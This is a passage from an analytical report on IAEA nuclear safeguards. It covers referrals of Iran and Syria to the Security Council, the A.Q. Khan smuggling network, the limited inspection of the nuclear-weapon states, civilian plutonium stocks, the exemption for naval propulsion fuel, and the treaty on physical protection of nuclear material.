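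| North Korea | Summer 1992: samples contradict its declaration | April 1993 | Under 1 year | The Council urged it to comply; first bomb test in 2006 |
| Libya | December 2003: government renounces its secret programme | March 2004 | 3 months | No penalty; Libya gave up the equipment |
| Iran | August 2002: exiles reveal a secret enrichment plant | February 2006 | 3½ years | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
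| Syria | September 2007: Israel bombs a reactor | June 2011 | 3¾ years | No Council action; case closed in 2026 |
| Iran | 2019: uranium particles at an undeclared site | September 2026 | About 7 years | Russia and China likely to block action |

The Board acted fastest when the state had lost a war or had confessed. Romania and Libya were already cooperating when it reported them, and the reports were mostly for the record. The exception was North Korea, which denied everything. The Board acted within a year, but its action did the least good there. The Security Council passed a resolution without sanctions, and North Korea later left the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

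In Syria's case the referral achieved nothing for more than thirteen years. Then Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities opened the files. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reports that the IAEA found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in the country, mostly in fuel rods. That is more than seven significant quantities (SQs), and it had never been under safeguards. On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. In *Syria* (UK government, 2026), Britain welcomed the result but still wanted to know where the uranium had come from.

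On the same day the Board referred Iran.

### Iran before the bombs

The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its enrichment. The United States left the deal in May 2018. That year, Israel published documents that its agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse, and named a site in the city where it said Iran had kept nuclear material. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. They found more at other undeclared sites.

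Meanwhile Iran expanded its declared programme. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and in 2022 it removed some of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, but they continued to verify its enriched uranium.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The finding concerned unexplained traces of old work. The Board did not accuse Iran of diverting its declared uranium, and it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

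Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety.

The IAEA Board's resolution of 10 June 2026 repeats a finding of non-compliance that the Board had made against Iran a year earlier, before the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes. The order matters because Iran can blame the strikes for much of what went wrong afterwards, but not for the finding.

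### Losing track of the uranium

The bombing ended the IAEA's continuity of knowledge, and Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium, a little under half, remains at one site, but has not been able to verify this. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not checked the material for seventeen months, although the goal is to check it every month.

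Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about in June 2025. They were due to visit it on the day the attacks began. According to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, and for a few weeks the two sides seemed close to restoring cooperation. Later that month the UN sanctions resolutions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force. On 20 November the IAEA's Board asked Grossi for a report on Iran before each quarterly Board meeting, and the same day Iran said the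 Cairo agreement was no longer in effect.

In a letter of 29 January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without information and access the agency would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their attacks killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials.

The Board completed the referral on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. It voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the resolution's four sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, said that the Statute made the report mandatory and that the Board had put it off at five meetings to give Iran a chance to change course. Russia, China and Iran replied that the decision had no legal basis. Given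 the "shall" in Article XII.C, that objection looks weak, but the sponsors' reading also means that the Board had neglected its duty for more than a year.

On 13 November Grossi sent his next report to the Board and the Security Council. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published the text in Persian. The IAEA still could not confirm the state of Iran's uranium stock or its enrichment work, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. At the Board's meeting the following week, Grossi told members that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Press accounts of the meeting, including Iranian ones, describe an exchange of statements and mention no new resolution.

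### Who caused the gap?

Iran blames the attackers. Its ambassador in Vienna did so before the Board in November 2025 (Najafi, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025), and in September 2026 he called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to strike its nuclear facilities again. It pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential. According to ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a partisan Iranian account, Iranian officials also worry that anything inspectors learn about the location of the uranium could help someone bomb it.

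China and Russia support this position. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* summarises a joint statement in which the two countries and Iran made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks and threats, and on credible assurances that neither would resume.

The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) gives the Western reply. The four governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but quote the IAEA as seeing no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They add, and Grossi agrees, that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has also told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the IAEA's Statute.

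Iran is right that the bombing interrupted the record of its uranium, since inspectors were still measuring the material until the bombing began. But the bombing doesn't explain Iran's poor answers over the previous six years, and damaged buildings don't prevent Iran from listing how much uranium it has left. Iran reasonably fears that such a list could be used to choose targets, and nobody has done much to address this fear. In terms of the inspection game, Iran is claiming that L, what a state loses by complying, has become very large.

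None of this proves diversion. The uranium may lie under rubble, or Iran may have moved it to a safer place or taken it for a weapon, and the IAEA cannot tell which. If Iran carried the canisters into a tunnel to protect them and told nobody, that would be diversion under the IAEA's 2001 glossary but not under Carlson's definition, which requires a forbidden purpose. The Board has gone no further than the wording of paragraph 19, that the agency "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion.

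### Does deterrence work?

The IAEA's statement for 2025 covered 182 states with comprehensive agreements, and the Board has found only a handful of them in non-compliance. This record is weak evidence that detection deters states, because most of the others probably never wanted a bomb. For a government that sees no benefit in a bomb, G is zero or less, and the formula predicts compliance even without inspections.

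*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts a violation as deterred if inspections leave a state with less to gain from cheating than from complying. This is a sensible test for an inspection plan, but nobody can apply it to past cases without knowing what governments wanted. South Korea and Taiwan took steps towards a bomb in the 1970s, and both stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected them. Losing that protection would probably have been a bigger penalty than anything the Security Council could have arranged.

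The better evidence that safeguards deter diversion is how states have cheated. Iraq, Libya and Syria all built or bought secret facilities at great expense. Iraq also had highly enriched fuel at its research centre, but turned to it only after invading Kuwait. No state is known to have taken an SQ of declared material from an inspected plant while claiming to comply. Inspections may well have discouraged states from diverting declared material. But the record would look the same if a few states had taken material from large plants and the accountants had missed it. And the governments that hid their work elsewhere were evidently not much deterred from wanting a bomb.

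The penalties have been inconsistent. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 but took no action against Syria. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria before any finding, and in 2025 it attacked Iran a day after one. By the time the Board referred Iran in 2026, the country had been through two wars and the UN sanctions were already back, so there was little left to threaten it with.

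A government watching all this might conclude that a secret programme is dangerous, but it might also notice that nobody has bombed North Korea since its first nuclear test. Some people in Tehran seem to be concluding that nuclear weapons offer protection. The Insider's *AP*, a Russian summary of the news agency's reporting, says that on 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the NPT.

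## How did the A.Q. Khan network escape a system built around states?

Iran's centrifuge programme grew out of drawings and parts bought from a smuggling ring. The ring's central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran one of his country's most secret laboratories. He also sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which all had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA at the time. Khan made his first known offer in January 1984, and the trade continued until the end of 2003.

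### From the Netherlands to Kahuta

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so an enrichment plant connects hundreds or thousands of them.

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor linked to Urenco, a European consortium developing centrifuges. According to *How Pakistan Became World's Only Muslim Nuclear-Powered Nation*, an opinion article from India's NDTV, Dutch investigators found that he had secretly copied classified blueprints and lists of suppliers. Krepon (2012) recounts in *The Battle of the Khans* that Khan, while still in Europe, offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister and was assigned to collect centrifuge plans. He returned to Pakistan in 1975, struggled to work under anyone else, and was given his own laboratory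 at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

Pakistan could not openly buy an enrichment plant, so Khan bought one in pieces, mostly from European companies. One trick, according to the journalist Mark Hibbs, cited in Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*, was to hide an order for a prohibited centrifuge component inside a much larger order for junk. Several of the middlemen who had supplied Pakistan in the 1980s later helped Khan supply Libya.

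### What three governments bought

Libya's purchases are the best documented because Libya admitted to them. In 2008 the IAEA reported that Khan had offered the country centrifuge technology in January 1984, and that the Libyans had declined because they lacked the people and the industry to use it. They agreed to a deal around 1990 but thought the drawings they received were poor value. A United Nations embargo in 1992 left much of the equipment they had ordered stranded in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some.

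Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a more advanced type, and later raised the order to 10,000, enough to make highly enriched uranium for several bombs a year. Parts for these began to arrive in quantity in December 2002, but Libya never received the rotors, the spinning parts that are hardest to make.

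The network also delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. If the uranium was natural, this was about a seventh of one significant quantity (SQ). In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, identifies them as nearly complete blueprints for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, and thinks Khan used them to persuade Libya to buy the more expensive centrifuges.

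Evidence on the other two customers, Iran and North Korea, comes largely from people with reasons to distort it. The IAEA has confirmed that the network offered Iran help in 1987. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash. Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) describes a December 2003 letter in which Khan told his wife that North Korea had received "some drawings and machines" in the late 1990s.

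### A factory in Shah Alam

Most of what is public about the supply chain comes from a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which relies heavily on Tahir's statements. The people and firms involved were scattered over several countries, and the police named all those below except the two men in South Africa:

| Place | Who | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Tahir | Ordered parts from SCOPE and forwarded shipments to Iran and Libya |
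| Malaysia | SCOPE, an engineering company, with Urs Tinner as consultant | Made aluminium centrifuge parts |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his son Marco | Supplied valves and other parts, and machine tools |
| Turkey | Two businessmen | Supplied castings, electric motors and power supplies |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer | Built pipework to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges |

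Tahir also said a British businessman had planned a workshop where Libya could make the parts it could not buy. The South African pipework never reached Libya, although Libya had paid for it. When Libya confessed, one text message between Wisser and Meyer read, "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all."

SCOPE's factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, employed about thirty people. It bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore branch of a German company, which didn't need special permission to sell it, and sent four shipments of finished parts to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The staff believed they were making equipment for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner took back each drawing once they had finished the part, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003 with his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

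The police concluded that SCOPE's managers knew nothing. That may be true, but the police had some reason to be lenient, because the prime minister's son was a large shareholder in the parent company.

### Nothing to weigh

Safeguards detected none of this in the countries where it began. Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the few plants it had put under inspection did not include Kahuta. The Netherlands had joined, but inspectors there checked uranium, and Khan copied blueprints without taking any uranium. Malaysia was also a member in good standing, and its police correctly said that its duties under the treaty concerned uranium, plutonium and thorium, and that no Malaysian law controlled the parts SCOPE had made.

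The network's customers were easier to hold to account because they had promised to declare their nuclear material. Libya failed to report its uranium hexafluoride, some laboratory uranium that arrived in mislabelled containers, and the design of its pilot centrifuge plant. But it said it had tested its centrifuges without uranium, and under the older rules inspectors had very little to find in a machine that held no nuclear material. The IAEA's 2008 report lists these failures and confirms that Libya had not diverted any of its declared material.

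### The *BBC China*

Intelligence agencies broke up the network. American and British officers had watched it for some time, and members of the Tinner family are suspected of helping the CIA. On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, at Taranto and seized five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Tahir had sent the parts from Dubai in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The boxes held 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for about a fifth of Libya's order.

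Even this operation missed some of the goods. Tahir claimed that Turkish castings on the same ship reached Libya, and that a consignment of power supplies followed two weeks later without trouble.

Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programme. *Wilderness of mirrors* (Barker, 2009) reports that one of the suspects in Switzerland claimed on television that his tips to American intelligence had forced the decision. The seizure probably hurried it, but Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States that March. After the announcement, Libya gave investigators documents and details of its payments, and the IAEA learned more from members of the network and from other governments. In February 2004, just over twenty years after the first offer to Libya, Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him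 the next day.

### New rules for private sellers

The United Nations Security Council responded by adopting Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports, brokering, transit and finance that could help them. It therefore relies on states to police non-state actors, whereas a safeguards agreement treats the state itself as the possible violator.

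That works only if the state is willing and able to do the job. A committee in New York collects reports on each country's laws, but it has no inspectors, and governments largely decide for themselves which controls are "appropriate" and "effective". Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so if Pakistan's leaders had authorised Khan's sales, he would fall outside the definition.

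President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, before the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo at Taranto. More than a hundred governments have since endorsed it, promising to stop and search suspicious cargoes in their own ports and waters or on ships flying their flags, as far as existing law allows. American officials presented the seizure as an early success, although the countries involved already had the powers they used. The initiative has no treaty or inspectors, China has not joined, and searches are useful only if someone knows which ship to stop.

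Malaysia had not accepted the Additional Protocol in 2003, so it did not have to report SCOPE's exports to the IAEA. Malaysian police argued that the protocol would have made no difference, since the seized parts were basic components that other industries also use. This is doubtful, because the protocol's list of reportable equipment includes casings and molecular pumps specially made for centrifuges, and the containers held 2,208 of each. But a government can only report exports it knows about, and Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not tell for certain from photographs what the parts were for.

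The IAEA set up a small unit in 2004 to study covert nuclear trade. Its staff compare shipping papers, interviews and purchase enquiries that companies have found suspicious. An enquiry about the high-strength steel used for centrifuge rotors can point to a hidden plant long before there is any uranium in it, which swipe samples cannot do. But companies and governments supply this information voluntarily, and a company is less likely to report an enquiry that led to a profitable sale than one it refused.

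### Thirty-nine forgotten binders

If the police recover a stolen can of plutonium, the thief no longer has it, but if they recover a computer file, any number of copies may remain elsewhere.

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners. Albright reports that the files included designs for nuclear weapons that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the design sold to Libya, and small enough to fit on Iranian or North Korean missiles. When a senior IAEA official told Pakistan about the designs, Pakistani officials realised that they must have come from Pakistan's own arsenal. Khan denied supplying them.

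On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of everything investigators had taken from the Tinner family, although it was evidence in a criminal case. *Fall Tinner* (2009), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, judged the order disproportionate. The justice ministry had known about the weapon plans for sixteen months, and nothing suggested an immediate danger. The United States had also proposed that a nuclear-weapon state take the plans and let Swiss prosecutors keep using them, but the cabinet never considered this.

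The destruction was also incomplete. The committees responsible for the inquiry (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen, 2010) report that a prosecutor came across 39 binders of Tinner papers in his office's archive in December 2008. The police had made an extra set for the prosecutors in 2006, and someone had archived it to save space, after which everyone forgot it. Other copies had reached two federal courts during appeals.

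When asked for advice, the IAEA said in June 2009 that a country without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess such plans. It accepted that a criminal trial could justify keeping them temporarily under strict control, but said that destroying them afterwards would be safest. It added that international law did not forbid Switzerland from holding the papers on uranium enrichment. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that after the Tinners' convictions for illegal exports became final, officials destroyed nearly all the remaining copies while IAEA representatives watched. Friedrich Tinner received a suspended sentence, and his sons had already spent enough time in custody to go free.

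Switzerland could at best account for the copies in Switzerland. The writers Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz claim that hard drives belonging to the family turned up in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa, according to International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up*. Dawn reports that analysts told the *New York Times* that destroying the files may also have made it harder to find out who else had received them.

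Still, a weapon design is of limited use without fissile material. Anyone with a copy of the Tinner files also needs roughly 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Libya had its drawings for about two years, and the IAEA found no sign that anyone there had worked on them or could have made the components.

### A private business or a state supplier?

Khan's partners were private individuals who worked for money, and Tahir described them as a loose network with no head and no hierarchy. No safeguards agreement bound any of them, so the network can seem like a threat that safeguards were never meant to handle.

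Every confirmed customer of the Khan network was a government that had signed a safeguards agreement. If the IAEA had been good at finding undeclared activities in Libya and Iran, it would not have mattered much who sold them the equipment. That failure of detection seems to explain the sales better than the sellers' private status does, since only a state could have used 10,000 centrifuges. But finding those activities would have been hard for inspectors in the 1990s, when neither country had accepted the Additional Protocol. Better detection in states also would not cover the network's design files, which may now belong to a private person with nothing to declare.

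Pakistan's government may also have been involved in the supply. It has always said the sales were unauthorised, and Khan took sole responsibility in his televised confession. But in the letter to his wife, he had written that one senior general asked him to help Iran, and that another took a $3 million bribe from North Korea and told him to deliver. He wrote the letter on the day a newspaper reported the arrest of his colleagues, when he needed someone else to blame. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that in 2008 Khan said his confession had not been voluntary and that Western suppliers had been behind the trade.

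The evidence from the shipments is harder to dismiss. Tahir said Khan had told him that centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. If so, it is hard to believe that nobody in authority noticed. The Tribune's *Pakistan — from ‘nuclear bazaar’ to diplomatic broker*, an Indian commentary, quotes intelligence sources as saying that army chiefs "looked the other way". Some officers very probably knew something, but there is no public proof that selling centrifuges was ever government policy, and the government's role may have differed from one customer to the next. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge parts, which helped to confirm that enriched uranium particles found in Libya had come in on imported equipment. It never let the agency question Khan, who died in 2021.

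## Why are the nuclear-weapon states nearly exempt?

Pakistan could keep inspectors out of Kahuta because it had never joined the NPT. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China did join, but inspectors see very little of their nuclear industries either. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at a total of ten facilities across the five countries. Worldwide it checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

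### Nothing to divert to

Safeguards under the NPT check whether countries that promised not to make nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. The five nuclear-weapon states never made it. Article II, which forbids making or acquiring such weapons, and the safeguards duty in Article III apply only to non-nuclear-weapon states. If France moved plutonium from a civil fuel factory to a warhead plant, an inspector who discovered the transfer would have found no breach of either article.

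The five have other duties under the treaty. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states get them, and they may export nuclear material to those states for peaceful use only if safeguards apply to it there. But the IAEA can check these exports in the receiving country. The five must also negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and the treaty provides no inspections for that.

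### An offer to competitors

During the treaty negotiations in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that inspections would burden their companies but not American and British competitors. Their companies would have to stop work for stocktaking and risk leaking trade secrets by letting foreigners into their plants. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to open American civil plants to the IAEA as well, and Britain made a similar promise. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by the British nuclear regulator ONR, still gives fear of commercial disadvantage as the reason for these agreements.

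The American agreement has been in force since 1980. It could satisfy competitors only if the IAEA followed the same procedures in an American plant as in a similar plant in West Germany, so the drafters could copy many clauses of the model agreement unchanged. But the agreement sets no limits on what the United States does with its material, and Article 1(b) lets the government add facilities to the list it offers, or remove them, "as it deems appropriate".

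### Three hundred on the list, one inspected

The IAEA does not have to choose any of the facilities a state offers. In the United States, officials first check that a facility has no "direct national security significance", and Congress then reviews the list. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says the IAEA usually selects plants that are involved in international trade or where safeguards work will improve the agency's methods.

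The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), a yearly Japanese review, gives the selections for 2024. The IAEA doesn't publish its inspection counts for these countries, but the French and British authorities do:

| State | Facilities offered | Selected in 2024 | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 300 | 1 store | Not published |
| Britain | All civil facilities, with exceptions for national security | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | 37 |
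| France | 17 | 1 enrichment, 1 reprocessing and 1 fuel plant | 10 visits, 61 person-days |
| China | Number not published | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | Not published |
| Russia | Number not published | 1 store | Not published |

The total was unchanged from the year before, when JAEA, Japan's atomic research agency, also counted ten. Three of the ten are enrichment plants, which sell to the same customers as plants in countries without nuclear weapons, so the selection still partly serves the original commercial purpose.

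The IAEA has inspected only about 20 US facilities since the early 1980s, in more than 700 visits, according to the conference paper *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. Some selected plants only send in their nuclear material accounts. The NRC counts four of its licensees among them.

All five states have also signed an Additional Protocol, but the versions differ. The American version allows visits to undeclared locations on much the same terms as the IAEA's model protocol, except where national security is involved. The British and French versions allow limited visits, and the Russian and Chinese ones allow none.

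### "Or had been withdrawn"

The IAEA's annual conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states is weaker than its conclusion about any other state. For 2024, it found that material under safeguards in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow. El Balad reports the same wording for 2025. The conclusion does not cover the rest of each country or what happened to the material after it was withdrawn.

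In its statement for 2018, the IAEA still reported "no indication of the diversion" of safeguarded material in the five states. By its statement for 2020, it had changed this to no indication of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards". The new wording is more accurate, because these states are entitled to withdraw material from safeguards. It also shows how little the inspections can establish, since a state that can withdraw material openly has hardly any reason to remove it secretly.

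### Who has the bomb material?

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent specialists, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of fissile material at the start of 2025: 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*.

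Most of the remaining plutonium is officially civilian, but nearly all of that is in nuclear-weapon states too. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) adds up national reports to 379 tonnes at the end of 2024:

| Country | Civilian plutonium held there |
|---|---|
| Britain | 140.9 tonnes |
| France | 113.7 tonnes |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes |
| United States | 49.4 tonnes |
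| Japan | 8.6 tonnes |

Four nuclear-weapon states therefore hold about 98 per cent of it, including 35.8 tonnes that belong to Japan. Together with the weapon stocks, this comes to about 1,610 tonnes, or 89 per cent of the world total. This sum includes the weapon stocks of India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which are small by comparison.

IPFM reports that 146 of the 379 tonnes are under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. The other 232 tonnes, or 29,000 significant quantities (SQs), almost exactly match the total that Britain, Russia and the United States own. IPFM apparently counts all of Britain's own plutonium as unsafeguarded, although the IAEA inspects two British stores. Euratom also inspected in Britain, but stopped after the country left the European Union.

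The reports themselves are voluntary. As of March 2026, China had submitted none for any year after 2016, when it declared 40.9 kg.

### India, Israel and Pakistan

India, Israel and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, but they never joined the NPT, so they have neither its duties nor the status of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Their item-specific agreements cover only listed plants and materials. The 2024 lists include 16 facilities in India, ten in Pakistan and one research reactor in Israel. That is 27 in total, nearly three times as many as in the five recognised states.

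A state such as India is more tightly bound than the United States or China on the items it has listed for safeguards. It promises not to use them to make nuclear weapons, so if an inspector finds material missing from a listed Indian reactor, India may have broken that promise. The IAEA therefore concluded for 2024 that the listed items "remained in peaceful activities", with no clause about material withdrawn from safeguards.

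However, these agreements place no limit on what the state does elsewhere. India has listed all the plants it calls civilian, but it decides which ones those are. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, requires some extra information but gives inspectors no wider access. Israel and Pakistan have not begun to negotiate an Additional Protocol. The agreements can assure a supplier that its reactor or fuel is not being used to make bombs, but imported fuel may still free domestic uranium for the weapons programme.

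### Submarines

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement gives states without nuclear weapons an exemption of their own, for submarine fuel and other non-explosive military uses. Italy and West Germany were instrumental in getting this clause included, according to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf 2025).

The state must declare that it will not use the material for weapons while safeguards are suspended. It has to agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances of the suspension and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA may not demand classified knowledge of the military activity or the right to approve it.

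Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls this a loophole. A submarine can run on weapon-grade uranium and spend months at sea, so inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge over material that can be used directly in a bomb. He also worries that other states could use the precedent.

No state has concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14 yet, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* noted in November 2026. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are each negotiating one. Australia's submarine programme is part of AUKUS, its 2021 security pact with Britain and the United States. Australia plans to buy three used American Virginia-class submarines, for delivery from the early 2030s, and later to build a new type developed with Britain.

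The fuel for Australia's submarines will arrive in "complete, welded power units" under a transfer agreement in force since January 2025, according to TRT World's *Australia signs deal with US, UK to exchange nuclear secrets under AUKUS*. Australia will be responsible for the spent fuel. Removing uranium from a sealed reactor would be slow and conspicuous, and the IAEA could count the units much as it counts fuel assemblies. But the agency would have to trust the suppliers about what was inside unless they let inspectors measure it.

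South Korea opened formal talks with the IAEA in September 2026 and held the first technical meeting on 8 October. It wants to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s. This uranium would be less dangerous than Australia's because a bomb-maker would normally want to enrich it further. But it would pass through a Korean fuel factory, which would have the same measurement problems as other bulk plants. Brazil is developing its own reactor and negotiating special procedures to protect the design.

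China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA Board's agenda, arguing that all member states should decide how paragraph 14 works. Its ambassador said the same about South Korea on 18 November 2026, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA has always negotiated safeguards confidentially with individual states. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) promises in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the finished Australian arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it or could just take note of it.

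China is a poor advocate for stricter checks because it has two facilities under safeguards and is missing eight years of plutonium reports. Still, the first arrangement will probably become the model for later ones, so other governments can fairly ask to examine it before it takes effect. Egypt, which is not in China's position, made the same point at the IAEA's General Conference in 2025.

### Is the exemption worth what it saves?

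The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace records that in 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again called on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Other states can also use the unequal treatment to argue against stricter inspection for themselves. Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol, points to a 2010 NPT conference document under which comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply everywhere once nuclear weapons are eliminated.

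However, comprehensive safeguards on the five nuclear-weapon states would not reach their weapon stocks, because they cover only peaceful activities. If the five ever gave up their weapons, inspectors would need to know how much material they had made to tell whether any was still hidden. Nobody outside these governments has measured most of it, and even the American government's own plutonium accounts are off by 2.4 tonnes. Inspecting civil reactors now would do little to fix that. Early checks on the weapon plants and their records would help more, but they would expose military secrets, and no treaty requires them.

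The usual defence of the exemption is that inspection money should go where new nuclear weapons could appear. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so counting fuel at an American power reactor cannot prevent it from acquiring them. The exemption also saves a substantial amount of inspectors' time. The French inspections took about 20 person-days per facility. At that rate, inspecting the 300 American facilities would take some 6,000 person-days a year, though this is probably too high because the French plants are unusually complex.

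This defence seems right for ordinary reactors, but it fails for the 232 tonnes of unsafeguarded civilian plutonium. The owners have accepted various obligations not to use that plutonium for military purposes, so inspectors would have something to verify. Stores are also cheaper to inspect than working factories because inspectors can rely largely on seals.

The American share would be the hardest to check. IPFM believes that most of the 44.8 tonnes the United States lists as "held elsewhere" is still in weapon components, and inspectors could not measure their shape or weight without learning something about how to build a warhead.

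## Who protects nuclear material from thieves and insiders?

Each government has to protect its nuclear material from terrorists, burglars and the people who work in its nuclear plants. This is called nuclear security, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. The IAEA uses safeguards to check whether a government is keeping its own promises. IAEA inspectors never see most American plutonium, but the US government still fences, guards and accounts for it because it does not want anyone to steal it.

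### A treaty without inspectors

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments adopted in October 1979. It obliged members to make the theft of nuclear material a crime, but its protection rules covered only civil material in international transport. In July 2005 the members agreed to extend those rules to nuclear plants and to material used or stored within a country. Ratification was slow, and the amendment did not enter into force until 8 May 2016. The IAEA's Director General said this had taken "nearly 11 years", according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

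The *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023) says each state must protect nuclear material against theft, quickly find and recover any that goes missing, protect material and plants against sabotage, and limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds. Each state should also license and inspect its plants, and keep the regulator independent of whoever promotes nuclear energy. Operators have the main responsibility for protecting their own sites.

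No outside inspector checks any of this. Responsibility for protection "rests entirely with that State", and a state must follow the treaty's principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

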